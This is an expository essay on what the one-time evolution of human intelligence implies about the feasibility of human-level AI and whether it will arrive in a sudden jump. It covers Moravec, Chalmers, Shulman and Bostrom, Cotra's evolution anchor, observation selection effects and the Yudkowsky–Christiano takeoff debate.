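# What the single evolution of human intelligence can tell us about AI, given that we are its product

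## One planet, one technological species and two inferences

As far as anyone knows, human-like intelligence, which can do science and build machines, has evolved only once. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have used that event as evidence since at least the 1970s, because it is the only completed case of mindless matter becoming able to do mathematics. They draw two conclusions from it, one about difficulty and one about speed.

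The inference about difficulty is that creating human intelligence cannot be very hard, since evolution did it. Natural selection produced human brains without foresight, so engineers, who have some foresight, should manage something comparable. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation with aviation before the aeroplane, when birds, bats and insects already showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) includes both versions and uses "human-level" to mean matching or exceeding human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

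Intelligence emerged suddenly in evolution, so it may emerge suddenly in AI. Humans are vastly more successful in certain ways than the other apes and other hominins, the members of the human lineage after it split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos (older texts often call them "hominids"). Yet little evolutionary time separates humans from these relatives, so AI research may also go from unimpressive to formidable in a short time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, lists this as the "hominid variation" argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), without endorsing it.

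The two inferences matter for different decisions. The first bears on whether and roughly when human-level AI will arrive, and the second on how much warning anyone will get. AI Impacts notes that a sharp jump would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or for a single deployment of a system to matter enormously.

### When things happened

| Event | Approximate date |
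|---|---|
| Formation of the Earth | 4.54 billion years ago |
| Last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 billion years ago (4.33 to 4.09) |
| Last common ancestor of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 1.8 to 1.7 billion years ago, possibly 2.05 |
| First animals | before 574 million years ago, possibly before 635 million |
| First nervous systems | somewhere between 539 million and more than 650 million years ago |
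| Split between the human and chimpanzee lineages | 6 to 7 million years ago (most estimates lie between 5 and 10) |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | about 2.8 million years ago |
| First *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago |
| End of habitability for complex life | 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now |

The older dates come from two kinds of evidence, which often disagree. Fossils and chemical traces in rock give minimum ages, because whatever left them must already have existed. Molecular clocks estimate time from the genetic differences between living organisms, using fossils of known age to set the rate of genetic change.

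Molecular clocks date life itself to well before the earliest evidence in rocks. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) dates that ancestor to 4.2 billion years ago, using genes that had already duplicated before it lived. The reconstructed organism had a genome coding for some 2,600 proteins, about as many as a modern bacterium, so life must have begun earlier still. *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* (Westall, 2025) reports only tenuous signs of life in rocks from 3.8 to 3.7 billion years ago and abundant signs from 3.5 billion. Life probably could not have survived the impact that formed the Moon, which would have sterilised the planet. Moody and colleagues dated that impact to 4.51 billion years ago, but Westall reports a newer estimate of about 4.36 billion, which would leave between 30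 and 270 million years for life to begin and evolve into the common ancestor.

The eukaryotic dates look firmer. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) place the common ancestor of eukaryotes between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago. In *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes*, Sandin, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used a quite different dataset and got about 1.775 billion years, close to the age of the oldest unambiguous eukaryotic fossils, about 1.75 billion years. Including one disputed fossil would push their estimate back to 2.05 billion.

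The date of the first animals is uncertain. Fatty molecules preserved in rock hint at animals before 635 million years ago, but fossil bodies go back only to 574 million. In *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024) recalibrated the molecular clocks and put the first animals in the early Ediacaran, a period that began about 635 million years ago. In *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026) revived the case for an older origin. They examined a Chinese fossil bed that is a candidate for setting the maximum age of animals because it contains no definite ones. A similar Mongolian bed has no definite animals either, although it dates from a time when animals certainly existed, so their absence from the Chinese bed is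 weak evidence that they had not yet evolved.

It is also unclear when nervous systems first evolved, and how many times. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* places early nervous systems in the late Ediacaran, before 539 million years ago. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* traces the first neurons to the ancestor that jellyfish and their relatives share with nearly all other animals, and dates the split between those two groups to more than 650 million years ago. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* says comb jellies probably evolved a nervous system independently, so there may have been two origins.

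The dates for *Homo* and *Homo sapiens* rest on the oldest fossils that specialists usually assign to each, a jaw from Ledi-Geraru in Ethiopia and remains from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. Older finds could push both dates back. The speed argument is appealing because the human line has been separate from the chimpanzee line for about one seven-hundredth of the Earth's history, and that proportion does not depend on these fossil dates.

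The last row of the table comes from models of the Earth's climate. The Sun will burn steadily for about another 5 billion years, but *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which the biosphere, or at least its land plants, dies much sooner from lack of carbon dioxide or from heat. On those figures, humans appeared after 70 to 80% of the available time had passed. Whether that lateness is a clue to improbable "hard steps" on the way to humans needs separate treatment.

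### What counts as a jump

AI Impacts measures the suddenness of an advance in years. It calls an advance a discontinuity when the advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from extrapolating past progress. The size of the discontinuity is how much longer the old trend would have taken to deliver the same gain. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. If a new version reaches 800 units, the gain is 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group records discontinuities of more than 10 years and calls those of 100 years or more "large".

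Large discontinuities in technological progress do occur. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counted ten clear cases across 37 technological trends. AI Impacts, the group behind the study, had sought out trends likely to contain them, so the true rate is presumably lower. It found that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, reduced the time needed to send a short message across the Atlantic by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate would have.

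The same yardstick is hard to apply to human evolution. It requires a measure with at least two earlier values, enough to make a trend, and there are no test scores for *Homo erectus*. Skulls give a series of brain volumes, but volume is only a stand-in for ability. AI Impacts also sets aside cases in which a measure goes from zero to its first positive value, because every measure does that once. For example, the first roller coaster was an infinite increase in the number of roller coasters. Much of what makes humans look so far ahead of chimpanzees is a first positive value of this kind. The number of books written and the distance travelled in space were both zero for all of history before humans, so we can learn little from a jump in either until someone connects it to a broader ability that earlier hominins already had in some degree.

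### Hard and sudden come apart

A transition was hard if it was improbable, meaning that it would happen on few planets with life, or only after a long wait. It was sudden if, once it began, the relevant ability rose much faster than it had before. Knowing how hard a transition was doesn't tell us how sudden it was, or vice versa.

The eukaryotic cell may be an example of something improbable and slow. All living eukaryotes share one origin. Mills and colleagues surveyed proposals for hard steps and found that origin among the most popular candidates, though they themselves doubt that it was improbable. Kay and colleagues dated duplications in 135 gene families and concluded that the cell took on the order of a billion years to assemble. In their account, it gradually acquired an internal skeleton, a membrane transport system and a nucleus between 3.0 and 2.25 billion years ago, and only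 later took in the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, its power supply. A published reply, *Eukaryogenesis*, objects that they infer a great deal from one type of analysis. Kay and colleagues also say that their starting date would change if someone discovered a closer living relative of the host cell. But the process would still have been slow if it had taken half as long.

The opposite combination is common in plants. A seedling sometimes inherits a doubled set of chromosomes, which can prevent it from breeding with its parents' species. Something close to a new species has repeatedly arisen this way in a single generation.

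Shulman and Bostrom's definitions of their two rival hypotheses blur the distinction slightly. Under Non-hard Intelligence, simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare, there is no smooth path, and intelligence evolves on perhaps one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. A path is smooth if each small change of design brings some benefit, which does not determine how fast a lineage evolves along it. A lineage could evolve slowly along a smooth path for half a billion years, then quickly once conditions began to reward intelligence.

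Extreme difficulty implies suddenness in one case, where no half-way design works at all and success has to come as a leap. But difficulty can also come from a long string of small unlikely steps, and such a history would look gradual throughout. It is therefore consistent to think that evolution's success shows AI to be feasible and to expect AI to arrive gradually. It is also consistent to regard human intelligence as a fluke and still expect that a project that happened to find a working design would see its results improve abruptly.

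### Asking the survivors

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have an operation. She thinks it is equally likely to be safe, with 90% of patients alive a year later, or dangerous, with only 10% alive. She phones last year's patients and asks everyone who picks up whether they survived. They all say yes. She learns nothing about the odds from their answers, because only survivors could pick up.

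This is the core of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be collected only where someone exists to collect it. Human evolution is an extreme case because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence arose on its own planet, however hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how much a piece of evidence should count. It is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on its rival. In Bayesian updating, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, the prior odds are multiplied by this ratio. In the telephone survey, a yes is certain on both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and even odds stay even. If she instead picks one name at random from the hospital's admissions register and finds that the patient is alive, the ratio is 9, because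 this result has a probability of 90% if the operation is safe and 10% if it is dangerous. Her even odds become 9 to 1 in favour of safety, or a probability of 90%.

Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary counterpart to the register. Suppose we don't know whether echolocation evolves on 1% or 100% of planets with comparable observers. Observers can exist without bats, so finding bats on Earth favours the second hypothesis by 100 to 1. By the same reasoning, finding humans on Earth favours neither of the corresponding hypotheses about intelligence. But this holds only under the Self-Sampling Assumption, one theory of how to reason about one's own existence, and a rival theory, the Self-Indication Assumption, leads to nearly the opposite conclusion.

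Having only one case is a separate problem. The patient from the register is an unbiased observation, and he was good evidence against a crude alternative. But if the woman wants to know whether survival is 60% or 50%, one living patient gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which moves her from even odds to a probability of about 55% that it is 60%. Ten patients drawn the same way, all alive, would move her to odds of about 6 to 1, while a thousand more telephone calls would not change her odds at all.

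Suppose astronomers heard from a hundred civilisations on other planets. Apart from the number within range, this would not show how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because astronomers could hear only from planets where it had. To learn that, they would have to examine planets with life, chosen without regard to whether anyone there could communicate. The hundred civilisations' histories would still be useful for the argument about speed, which depends on variation in how quickly ability rose, because some might describe a sharp rise and others a slow one.

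## The case that evolution shows human-level AI to be feasible

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, blamed the slow progress of AI on slow computers. In his own field, machine vision, a respectable program of the time could tell whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. He estimated that the human visual system does the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations on a million-pixel image every second. Subtracting the local average brightness from every point would count as one operation. The PDP-10, the standard research computer of the day, needed at least 160 seconds for each one. That made it 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision, or perhaps 100,000 times if a general-purpose machine could skip some of the work.

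Moravec's comparison of AI with birds and aeroplanes is part of this complaint, because he was most interested in the power that flight requires. He wrote that an aircraft with too little power for its weight is heartbreakingly hard to design, whereas with enough power a shingle will fly. Once a clumsy aircraft is in the air, designers can improve it by experiment, and he expected AI to develop in the same way.

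The analogy rests on a general rule that if something evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. Moravec argued that evolution and engineering face the same search problem and reduce it in the same way. Suppose a device has 20 parts and each part could take 10 forms. Trying every combination takes $10^{20}$ trials, but perfecting the device as four separate subassemblies of five parts each takes only 400,000. Evolution built in stages like this, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs, and so do engineers, who can also plan ahead and share ideas. The saving depends on being able to tell a good subassembly from a bad one before the whole device works, and it isn't obvious that intelligence can be divided into parts that can be judged separately.

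Moravec also stated the rule in reverse, that if our technology cannot build a thing, we should not expect to find it in nature. That was plainly false in 1976, when nobody could build a bacterium. The rule is more plausible as a claim about what engineers will eventually be able to build, and Moravec had some grounds for confidence in that claim. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that computers' information-handling capacity was growing about ten million times as fast as nervous systems had grown during our evolution.

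In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a critic doubted that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times as powerful, and thought existing machines might be enough with the right program. Moravec believed the hardware gap could close in ten years and human equivalence might arrive by the next decade. His timetable was wrong, but that hardly shows that engineers will never match what evolution produced.

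Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, was more cautious about dates. He used "before long" to mean within centuries, although he gave better than even odds to human-level AI before 2100 and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. His two premises were that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that, if evolution could, we probably can too. He added "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises to answer the objection that evolution may have needed enormous luck. Anyone who thinks it did must then reject the first premise instead of the second, and Chalmers thought the first remained plausible.

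But the added words cover two claims with very different support. Biologists have excellent reasons to think that evolution worked without supernatural help. It is much less clear whether it also worked without extraordinary luck, and an opponent of the argument needs to doubt only the second claim.

### Two arguments that share a premise

Shulman and Bostrom gave the question of luck a premise of its own. They also noticed that people were running two arguments together. One of them, the argument from problem difficulty, goes as follows:

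1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If building it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

It follows that engineers will probably build human-level AI before too long. Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth.

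The third premise treats evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, defends it by comparing the two kinds of search. Random mutation explores only nearby variations on what already exists, while people have theory, planning and foresight. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are hard for evolution and fairly easy for a modern civilisation. Engineers sometimes beat evolution by a wide margin, then, but they also sometimes lag behind it for a long time, as with the bacterium. Shulman allows that the speed-up may vary from problem to problem.

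The argument can persuade only people who trust engineers to match evolution's ordinary achievements but not its lucky ones. Their confidence in AI researchers has to come from something other than evolution, such as the researchers' record so far. People with too little confidence will reject the third premise. For people with a great deal of it, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, evolution is irrelevant, because sufficiently clever engineers could solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution.

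The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on computing power instead of human cleverness. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate programs, scores each on some task, and makes the next generation by copying the best scorers with random changes. The argument's first two premises are the same as before, but the third is now that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the optimisation natural selection carried out in our evolutionary past. If so, people will be able to produce human-level AI by running genetic algorithms, without understanding how intelligence works.

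Both arguments assume that evolving intelligence was not hard. Our own existence may be no evidence for this, since any evolved observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet, however hard that was.

### The price of repeating evolution

People can check the argument from evolutionary algorithms with arithmetic. Shulman and Bostrom count evolution only from the first nervous systems, because they think engineers with electric power do not need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. This choice matters a good deal because there are more than $10^{30}$ prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) in the world but only about $10^{19}$ insects. Shulman and Bostrom note that Eric Baum disagreed, arguing that some advances relevant to AI came earlier, in the organisation of the genome.

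They then counted neurons, because testing the candidates takes most of the computation in a genetic algorithm, and testing a brain means running it. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, a generous assumption of 100,000 each, insects would have $10^{24}$ in total. Multiplying by ten to include small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals gives $10^{25}$ neurons alive at any one time. Humans account for very little of this total, since before farming they had fewer than $10^{18}$ neurons between them.

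To simulate a billion years of neural activity in one year, a computer must run every neuron a billion times faster than real time. That comes to $10^{25} \times 10^{9} = 10^{34}$ seconds of neuron activity in each second of running time. The total computation also depends on how much is needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which varies with the level of detail. Nobody knows how much detail is necessary.

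| Type of model | Operations to simulate one neuron for one second | Speed needed (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | $10^{34}$ to $10^{35}$ |
| Very simple model of a single neuron | 1,000 | $10^{37}$ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | $10^{40}$ |
| Detailed model dividing the neuron into compartments | $10^{9}$ to $10^{10}$ | $10^{43}$ to $10^{44}$ |

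Shulman and Bostrom give the range as $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). The top agrees with the table, but the bottom looks like a slip, because their stated inputs give at least about $10^{34}$. Reaching $10^{31}$ would mean using only one operation per neuron for every 17 minutes of simulated life. The lower figure makes the argument look slightly better than it should, but it doesn't change their conclusion.

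They concluded that the hardware was far out of reach. Japan's K computer, then the most powerful in the world, ran at $10^{16}$ FLOPS, and ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, even the published low figure would take a century to reach, the corrected low figure about 120 years, and the high one nearly 190.

All of these figures are speeds, which are easy to confuse with totals. A year has about $3 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, so a machine running at $10^{34}$ FLOPS for a year performs about $3 \times 10^{41}$ operations. If the project took ten years instead of one, the necessary speed would fall by a factor of ten but the total would stay the same. Forecasters usually state the computation used to train an AI system as a total, so the total is the number to compare with present systems.

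### Waste and luck

Rerunning evolution faithfully would be an inefficient way to search for intelligence, since natural selection favours intelligence only where it helps animals survive and reproduce. A cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to mature, and in a very dangerous environment it may die before it benefits from the extra learning. Much of the selection on Earth was for traits unrelated to intelligence, as in the continual coevolution of parasites and immune systems. Lethal mutations keep recurring, and lineages get stuck with designs that no small change can improve. Engineers could avoid much of this. They could also set a series of gradually harder tests, each of which might take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life.

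Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for estimating the savings. They wrote that, for all anyone knew, the figure could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Taking 5 orders off the top of the range leaves $10^{39}$ FLOPS, far beyond any foreseeable machine. Taking 25 off the corrected bottom leaves $10^{9}$, about the speed of a desktop computer in 2000. A range this wide can't support a premise about what will happen "before long". Shulman and Bostrom reached much the same conclusion, and said that defenders would have to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty.

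But simulating an environment could increase the computation needed, because the neuron count leaves out bodies and surroundings. Evolution took place in a physically realistic world that nobody had to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a good training environment would need to resemble that world closely, and point out that AI programs often learn in very abstract settings. They also consider letting simulated brains control robots in the real world. That would avoid simulating any physics, but the robots would live at the speed of real animals, and the important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

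All of these estimates assume that one run would be enough. If intelligence evolves on a fraction $p$ of planets with life, a project would have to simulate $1/p$ planets on average to get one success, and the computation required grows by the same factor. A chance of one in a thousand adds three orders of magnitude. Simulating exactly 1,000 such planets would give about a 63% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 planets. Under Hard Intelligence, where $p$ is one in $10^{1000}$, the computation required rises by a thousand orders of magnitude, and reducing it by 25 orders of magnitude makes no practical difference. The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore depends far more on the non-hard premise than on any forecast about computers.

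The multiplier overstates the difficulty in two cases. First, only luck in the part of history that engineers must repeat should count. Shulman's example is multicellular life, which may have been very improbable, but nobody needs to reinvent it because we already have computers. Second, engineers can save their progress. Suppose the route from the first neurons to human brains had three improbable stages, each with a chance of one in a thousand. Evolution would get through all three on about one planet in a billion. An engineer who could recognise success at each stage and restart from there would need about 3,000 attempts on average. Moravec's subassemblies save effort in the same way and have the same weakness, because someone has to recognise a promising half-way design, perhaps in a creature that does nothing impressive yet.

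### The evolution anchor

The best-known later use of this sum is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated the brain as a proof of concept, reasoning that whatever amount of computation "trained" the human brain should be able to train a general intelligence. There is no single right way to measure that amount, so she used six hypotheses, which she called anchors.

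The evolution anchor estimates the computation needed to train transformative AI as the total performed by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra's median estimate was about $10^{41}$ operations with 2020 algorithms, and she expected better algorithms to reduce this to about $10^{36}$ by 2100. The corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, $3 \times 10^{41}$ operations, is close to her 2020 figure. But the two figures agree only under the neuron model that needs the least computation. A realistic electrical model would raise Shulman and Bostrom's total a millionfold.

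Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast. She put 65% on three hypotheses based on neural networks, which combine an estimate of the human brain's computing power with estimates, drawn from machine-learning research, of how much data such a network would need. She put another 10% on the possibility that every anchor was much too low. Her forecast therefore did not depend heavily on repeating evolution, but the evolution anchor still gave a rough upper limit, an amount of computation with which even a very inefficient method should succeed.

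That ceiling is only as reliable as the non-hard premise. The figure of $10^{41}$ operations covers only animals on Earth and leaves out planets where animals evolved but nothing like us followed. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* raises the objection that evolution may amount to one search running on many planets and succeeding on only a few, in which case a count from a successful planet makes the problem look easier than it is.

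In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed proposed corrections of this sort in *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors*. Ege Erdil's correction for selection effects added up to six orders of magnitude, giving a range of $10^{41}$ to $10^{47}$ operations. Six orders corresponds to one success per million planets, and someone who took Hard Intelligence seriously would have no reason to limit the correction to that. Corrections for the environment varied even more. Nuño Sempere's low estimate for simulating surroundings added about $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations and his high one at least $4 \times 10^{29}$, which still left the total at about $10^{41}$. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would bring it to $10^{60}$. Marius Hobbhahn thought the anchor was too high because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient, and he proposed cutting its weight to 3%.

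### What the argument is still for

Published estimates for the largest training runs have reached about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The figures below are all totals.

| Computation | Total operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain over 30 years (Cotra's lifetime anchor) | $10^{24}$ |
| Largest AI training runs, by published estimates | $5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| All animal brains since the first neurons (Cotra's evolution anchor) | $10^{41}$ |
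| Shulman and Bostrom's simulation, with the low end corrected | $3 \times 10^{41}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ |
| The evolution anchor repeated on a million planets | $10^{47}$ |

Present systems have thus used about 500 times as much computation as the lifetime anchor, but the evolution anchor is still about 200 trillion times larger than what they have used. The lifetime figure is an estimate of the brain's speed, $10^{15}$ operations per second, multiplied by the billion or so seconds in 30 years. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Cotra gave the lifetime hypothesis a weight of only 5%, and thought that this much computation would have cost around $10 million in 2019. Companies have exceeded the lifetime anchor without producing anything that everyone would call human-level, so her low weight seems to have been reasonable.

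Cotra was less accurate about the pace. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a 2025 check by John Crox found she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which is raw computation adjusted for better algorithms. Even so, if raw computation grew fivefold every year, going from $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to $10^{41}$ would take about 20 years.

Developers train today's leading AI systems by gradient descent rather than by simulating evolution. Gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each of a neural network's adjustable numbers would reduce the network's error on a batch of examples, then adjusts them all slightly at once. A genetic algorithm gets much less information from each trial, because it measures only how well a whole candidate did. Chalmers had listed machine learning as a route to AI separate from brain emulation, artificial evolution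 and direct programming.

The examples that modern AI systems learn from are largely text and images that people made, so the systems start from the products of an intelligence that had already evolved. This makes modern AI a poor test of the non-hard premise. Even if human intelligence were a one-in-$10^{1000}$ fluke, a machine could still learn a great deal from what people wrote. Modern AI does provide a little evidence for the premise, because Non-hard Intelligence includes the claim that simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, and gradient descent is fairly simple. But these systems need a large body of human thought to learn from, and evolution had to produce intelligence without one.

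In the 1970s, the case that human-level AI was feasible rested mostly on the evolutionary argument. Moravec's direct evidence included a chess program that had won the Minnesota Open and programs that could interpret speech with a vocabulary of a hundred words. Machines now write working software and solve difficult problems in mathematics, so we need little evidence from animals and their evolution to show that machines can have these abilities. Whether any system is human-level in Shulman and Bostrom's sense, across virtually all domains of interest, is still disputed.

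If human brains can do something that no AI system can, then at least one physical device can do it, and Cotra estimates that it needs something like $10^{15}$ operations per second. This holds however lucky evolution was, because unlikely events are still possible. But it doesn't show how hard the design is to find. A newborn's brain already has a structure that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and the lifetime anchor doesn't account for that evolution.

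The non-hard premise would become important again if learning from human data stopped short of human-level AI. Developers would then have to find the missing design by some other kind of search, and would want to know how much compute a blind search takes. The evolution anchor suggests some 14 orders of magnitude more than the largest training runs so far, though engineers could reduce this by searching more efficiently. If intelligence was a fluke, however, even a search of that size would have only a small chance of success.

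## The case that human origins predict a sharp jump in AI, and the main reply

The argument about speed concerns only the last few million years, when apes already existed, so it could be sound even if their existence was a fluke. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a long exchange between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In one chapter, "Surprised by Brains", Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have watched the whole universe without meeting an intelligent being, and who disagree about the prospects of the first hominins. The sceptic argues that because chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominins, they will be 95% as good at trading ideas if hominins turn out to be good at it. This prediction is badly wrong, even though it is a sensible extrapolation from everything the sceptic knows.

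Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Humans and chimpanzees are close in ancestry, genes and brain anatomy.
2. They are far apart in what they achieve.
3. Natural selection favoured intelligence all along, with roughly steady pressure.
4. So a little more of the same selection, applied to an ape's brain, produced an enormous gain, which suggests that intelligence has a threshold.
5. AI developers will meet a similar threshold, so AI will improve in a sharp jump.

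Hardly anyone disputes that human and chimpanzee brains are similar. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no extra part for engineering. Our prefrontal cortex is more developed and some of the wiring differs, but the main visible difference is that our brains are three or four times larger. Scientific American's *An Unlikely Ascendancy* gives a similar ratio for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. A human cortex laid flat would cover four sheets of letter paper, and a chimpanzee's would cover one.

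Brain size alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, were enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner. He thinks most of the difference lies in how the brain works.

A small difference in design could have a large effect, as it can in a nuclear reaction. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others, and the reaction grows or shrinks depending on how many further splits each one causes on average. At 0.9994, the reaction shrinks to a quarter of one percent of its original size after 10,000 rounds. At 1.0006, the figure for the first self-sustaining reactor in 1942, it grows 400-fold. One more layer of uranium and graphite accounted for the difference between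 the two figures. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement uses this comparison to explain how a huge gap in ability opened even though our ancestors' brains improved gradually.

Yudkowsky also suggests a cascade, in which each improvement makes the next one worth having. In his exchange with Hanson, he guesses that modelling other minds led to modelling one's own, then to language and politics, which increased the rewards for outwitting others. A lineage could make such a series of improvements quickly under constant selection. He admits that fossils can't confirm the order and that he has only one case.

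In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he also concludes from the same history that improvements to hominin intelligence did not become steadily harder to find. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, the lineage should save the energy and evolve a smaller brain, but hominin brains grew. He infers that an AI able to improve itself would speed up instead of stalling. This claim concerns AI that does its own research, whereas the threshold argument predicts a jump even if people do all the research.

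### Was selection steady?

Yudkowsky says that evolution worked in essentially the same way throughout the history of mammals, with no innovation on the scale of sexual reproduction. But the traits it favours can still change, and he concedes that they almost certainly did in hominins. Brains matter far more in contests between humans than in contests between scorpions. He even considers that selection on brains may have become a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus* appeared.

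Standard formulas from population genetics give the size of this effect. If a mutation increases its carriers' average number of offspring by a fraction $s$, it has a probability of about $2s$ of spreading through the whole population, and takes about $2\ln(N)/s$ generations to do so, where $N$ is the number of individuals. For a population of 500,000 and an advantage of 3%, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations, or about 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. If the advantage were only 0.1%, the chance would be 0.2% and the time some 650,000 years. A new way of life that made the reproductive advantage of cleverness 30 times larger could therefore make it evolve much faster, even if there were no threshold in how brains work.

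Fossil skulls fit a change of this kind. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, brain size changed little between six and four million years ago, and the fourfold expansion began about 2.5 million years ago, at the same time as the ice ages. A cascade could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell the two apart from the skulls. The skulls do show that brains grew slowly. *An Unlikely Ascendancy* cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate of a tablespoonful every 100,000 years, which is about four thousandths of a millilitre per generation. Growth would still have been gradual if the true rate was several times higher.

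Yudkowsky replies that stronger selection removes the need to suppose that improvements were getting easier, but doesn't show that they were getting harder. A mutation with a tiny advantage would rarely spread, so each one that did must have brought an appreciable benefit. This is a good argument that each mutation led to appreciably more offspring, but a weaker one that each brought a large gain in ability, because being slightly cleverer can make a big difference when rivals compete for a single prize. Yudkowsky allows for this in the case of sexual selection, where everyone wants the cleverest mate, but he thinks it would take a strained reading of the record to make it explain everything.

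### Christiano's reply

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the most influential reply in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which he and Yudkowsky later debated passage by passage (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless at human tasks because selection favoured whatever helped them survive and reproduce among other chimpanzees, which did little for technology or the accumulation of knowledge. In his view, evolution makes smooth progress on the narrow quantity it selects for, while other traits can change very quickly. If selection began to favour culture and toolmaking only late in our history, a rapid rise in those abilities reflects that change in selection and is weak evidence about intelligence.

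An obvious objection is that selection for reproduction should have favoured intelligence from the start, since intelligence eventually helped so much with reproduction. Christiano replies that natural selection doesn't favour skills just because they will matter most to an animal's distant descendants. He adds that selection acts mainly on individuals, and an individual who teaches the next generation may gain very little from it even if the group gains a lot.

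AI developers choose designs for their usefulness at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise much more smoothly. An AI at the chimpanzee stage on the way to human level would already do a good part of what people want. AI Impacts makes a similar point about evolution, arguing that if selection had favoured human-like success, it could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat less capable.

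Even a smooth, or "slow", takeoff would greatly accelerate economic growth. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At growth of 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

His reply also limits how much the human case should raise anyone's confidence that intelligence has a threshold. Suppose that, before considering human evolution, you give the changing-selection story a probability $q$ whether or not there is a threshold, and that the story would guarantee a jump. A jump then has a probability of at least $q$ without a threshold and at most 1 with one, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a threshold is at most $1/q$. If $q$ is 50%, someone who began at 20% for a threshold can rise to 33% at most. If $q$ is 10%, the reply is weaker, and the same person could reach 71%. The ratio may be smaller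 still if observers would tend to find a sudden transition in their past anyway.

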